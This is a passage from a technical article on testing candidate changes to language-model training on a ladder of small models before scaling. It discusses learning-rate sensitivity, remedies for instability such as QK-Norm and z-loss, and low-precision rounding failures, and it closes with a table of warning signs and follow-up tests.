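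The remedies used on large models also worked on the small ones. With QK-Norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Z-loss, a penalty that keeps the output scores near a fixed level, prevented the second failure. µP kept the best learning rate about the same as models grew but did not widen the range of rates that worked well, so good scaling rules do not replace this test.

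Wortsman and colleagues measure learning-rate sensitivity as the average amount by which the final losses in a sweep exceed the best one. They cap each run's loss at that of an untrained model, about 10.4 with their vocabulary. If the best loss is 3, one complete failure among the seven learning rates adds about 1.1 to the sensitivity. Sensitivity rose as models grew, and faster with depth than with width.

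They also predicted a failure before it happened. Without QK-Norm, every run whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 diverged. A curve fitted to smaller models implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01, and it diverged when they trained it. Gradient size was another early warning sign. As models grew, their gradients shrank toward 10^-8, the small constant that AdamW adds to the gradient's recent size before dividing by it. When gradients are that small, the constant makes updates too small. Lowering it to 10^-15 improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate.

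Later work found failures that a short sweep would miss. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training, but then the loss rose in the run with the higher rate and never recovered.

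Rounding contributes to the failure. AdamW lets the average of all output scores drift upward, which is harmless in exact arithmetic because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512, so scores of 0.2 and 0.9 both round to 256 after a drift of 256. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision prevented the failure, and so did training that layer with plain gradient descent and momentum.

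The same failure occurred in a 28-million-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.1 on about 28 times the compute-optimal amount of data. Such a run takes roughly 2.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, about as many as one run on the middle rung above, so adding one for each finalist requires little extra compute.

High learning rates do not reproduce every failure. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) compared 540-million-parameter models that diverged because of noisy training text with models that diverged because of high learning rates. In the high-rate runs, divergence became possible once attention scores passed 4,000. The runs on noisy text never reached that level, even when all of them diverged. A search that changes the data therefore also needs a test on realistically noisy text.

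The learning-rate schedule also matters. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained with a falling learning rate, whose loss spikes came mostly in the first 40 percent of the run. In small runs, its developers had found that spikes were more frequent when the averaging time set jointly by weight decay and learning rate was poorly chosen, so they tuned it explicitly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a later family of models, with up to 375 billion parameters, for which the developers held the learning rate at its peak in all but one run. Spikes then continued late into training, and the developers suspect that the constant rate was the cause. A ladder of short runs with falling rates would be a poor test for a target run with a constant rate.

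### Three objections to a ladder

A team with barely enough compute for the search can still measure transfer by searching on a smaller model and using its usual proxy as the largest size tested. However, very small models are harder to tune and noisier to compare. If a team has enough compute for only one size, the DataDecide results suggest ranking candidates on the largest model it can train. That will often pick good candidates, but it provides no estimate of how their gains change with scale.

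A search can also overfit to the ladder. If an agent sees the scores from all three rungs for long enough, it will find edits that suit those three models, their shared text and their shared schedule. The search that produced Lion overfitted to its proxy in a similar way. Withholding all the higher rungs would reduce the risk, but agents seem to extrapolate better when they can compare scales. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent the lower rungs, use the top rung only for promotion, and keep the held-out scale secret. The random seeds and validation text should also differ between rungs.

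The hardest problem is a useful change that shows no gain on the lowest rung. For example, a variant might have a reducible loss 1 percent higher than the baseline's at 1 unit and an exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.050. Its multiplier would be 0.82 on the lowest rung, 1.01 on the middle one, 1.24 on the top one and 1.53 at the held-out scale. Any search that keeps the best scorers at 1 unit would reject it. Safdar and Saadeldin describe keep-or-discard rules as greedy hill-climbing and suggest reserving part of the budget for bold ideas and developing some alternatives separately.

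On this ladder, four reserved places on the middle rung would use 32 units of compute. They could go to changes with a specific reason to help more at scale, such as making better use of depth, if someone writes the reason down before the test. Testing a few randomly chosen rejected candidates would help estimate how many good changes the lowest rung discards. Even so, with hundreds of rejected candidates, four places will miss most of the changes that help only at larger scale, and no known method finds them with little compute.

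Stability improvements are a special case because a second score can detect them on small models. QK-Norm, for example, may do little for a small model's loss at the best learning rate, but it greatly widens the range of learning rates at which the model trains. Measuring learning-rate sensitivity for candidates with nearly equal losses would reveal this benefit.

### Warning signs and next tests

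| Warning sign | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's gain disappears in a fresh run on the same rung | Lucky seed or data order | Repeat both recipes with new seeds and a new data order |
| One candidate's multiplier falls from rung to rung | Scale-specific trick, or settings that transfer badly | Retune both recipes equally on the top rung |
| Every candidate's multiplier falls together | Baseline poorly tuned on the lowest rung, or one unlucky baseline run | Retune and repeat the baseline on that rung |
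| Gain at a fixed time but not at a fixed number of tokens | Faster code, or a model that suits the time limit | Time both recipes on the target hardware |
| Very large gain from a small edit | Leaked tokens, a timing error, or a missing standard component | Read the code; change a later token and check that earlier predictions stay the same |
| Gain only at one learning rate | Inherited settings that suit the candidate | Sweep the learning rate for both recipes |
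| Attention or output scores grow with each rung | Instability that larger models will reach at normal learning rates | Sweep high learning rates on a small, deep model; add QK-Norm or z-loss to both recipes |
| Loss rises late in a long run that looked healthy | Output scores drifting in low precision | Repeat with the output layer in 32-bit precision |
| Gradients shrink towards AdamW's added constant | Updates becoming too small | Lower the constant and compare |
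| Multiplier steady on the ladder but low at the held-out scale | Overfitting to the ladder, or a trend that changes above it | Retune both recipes there, then make that scale a rung and choose a new held-out scale |
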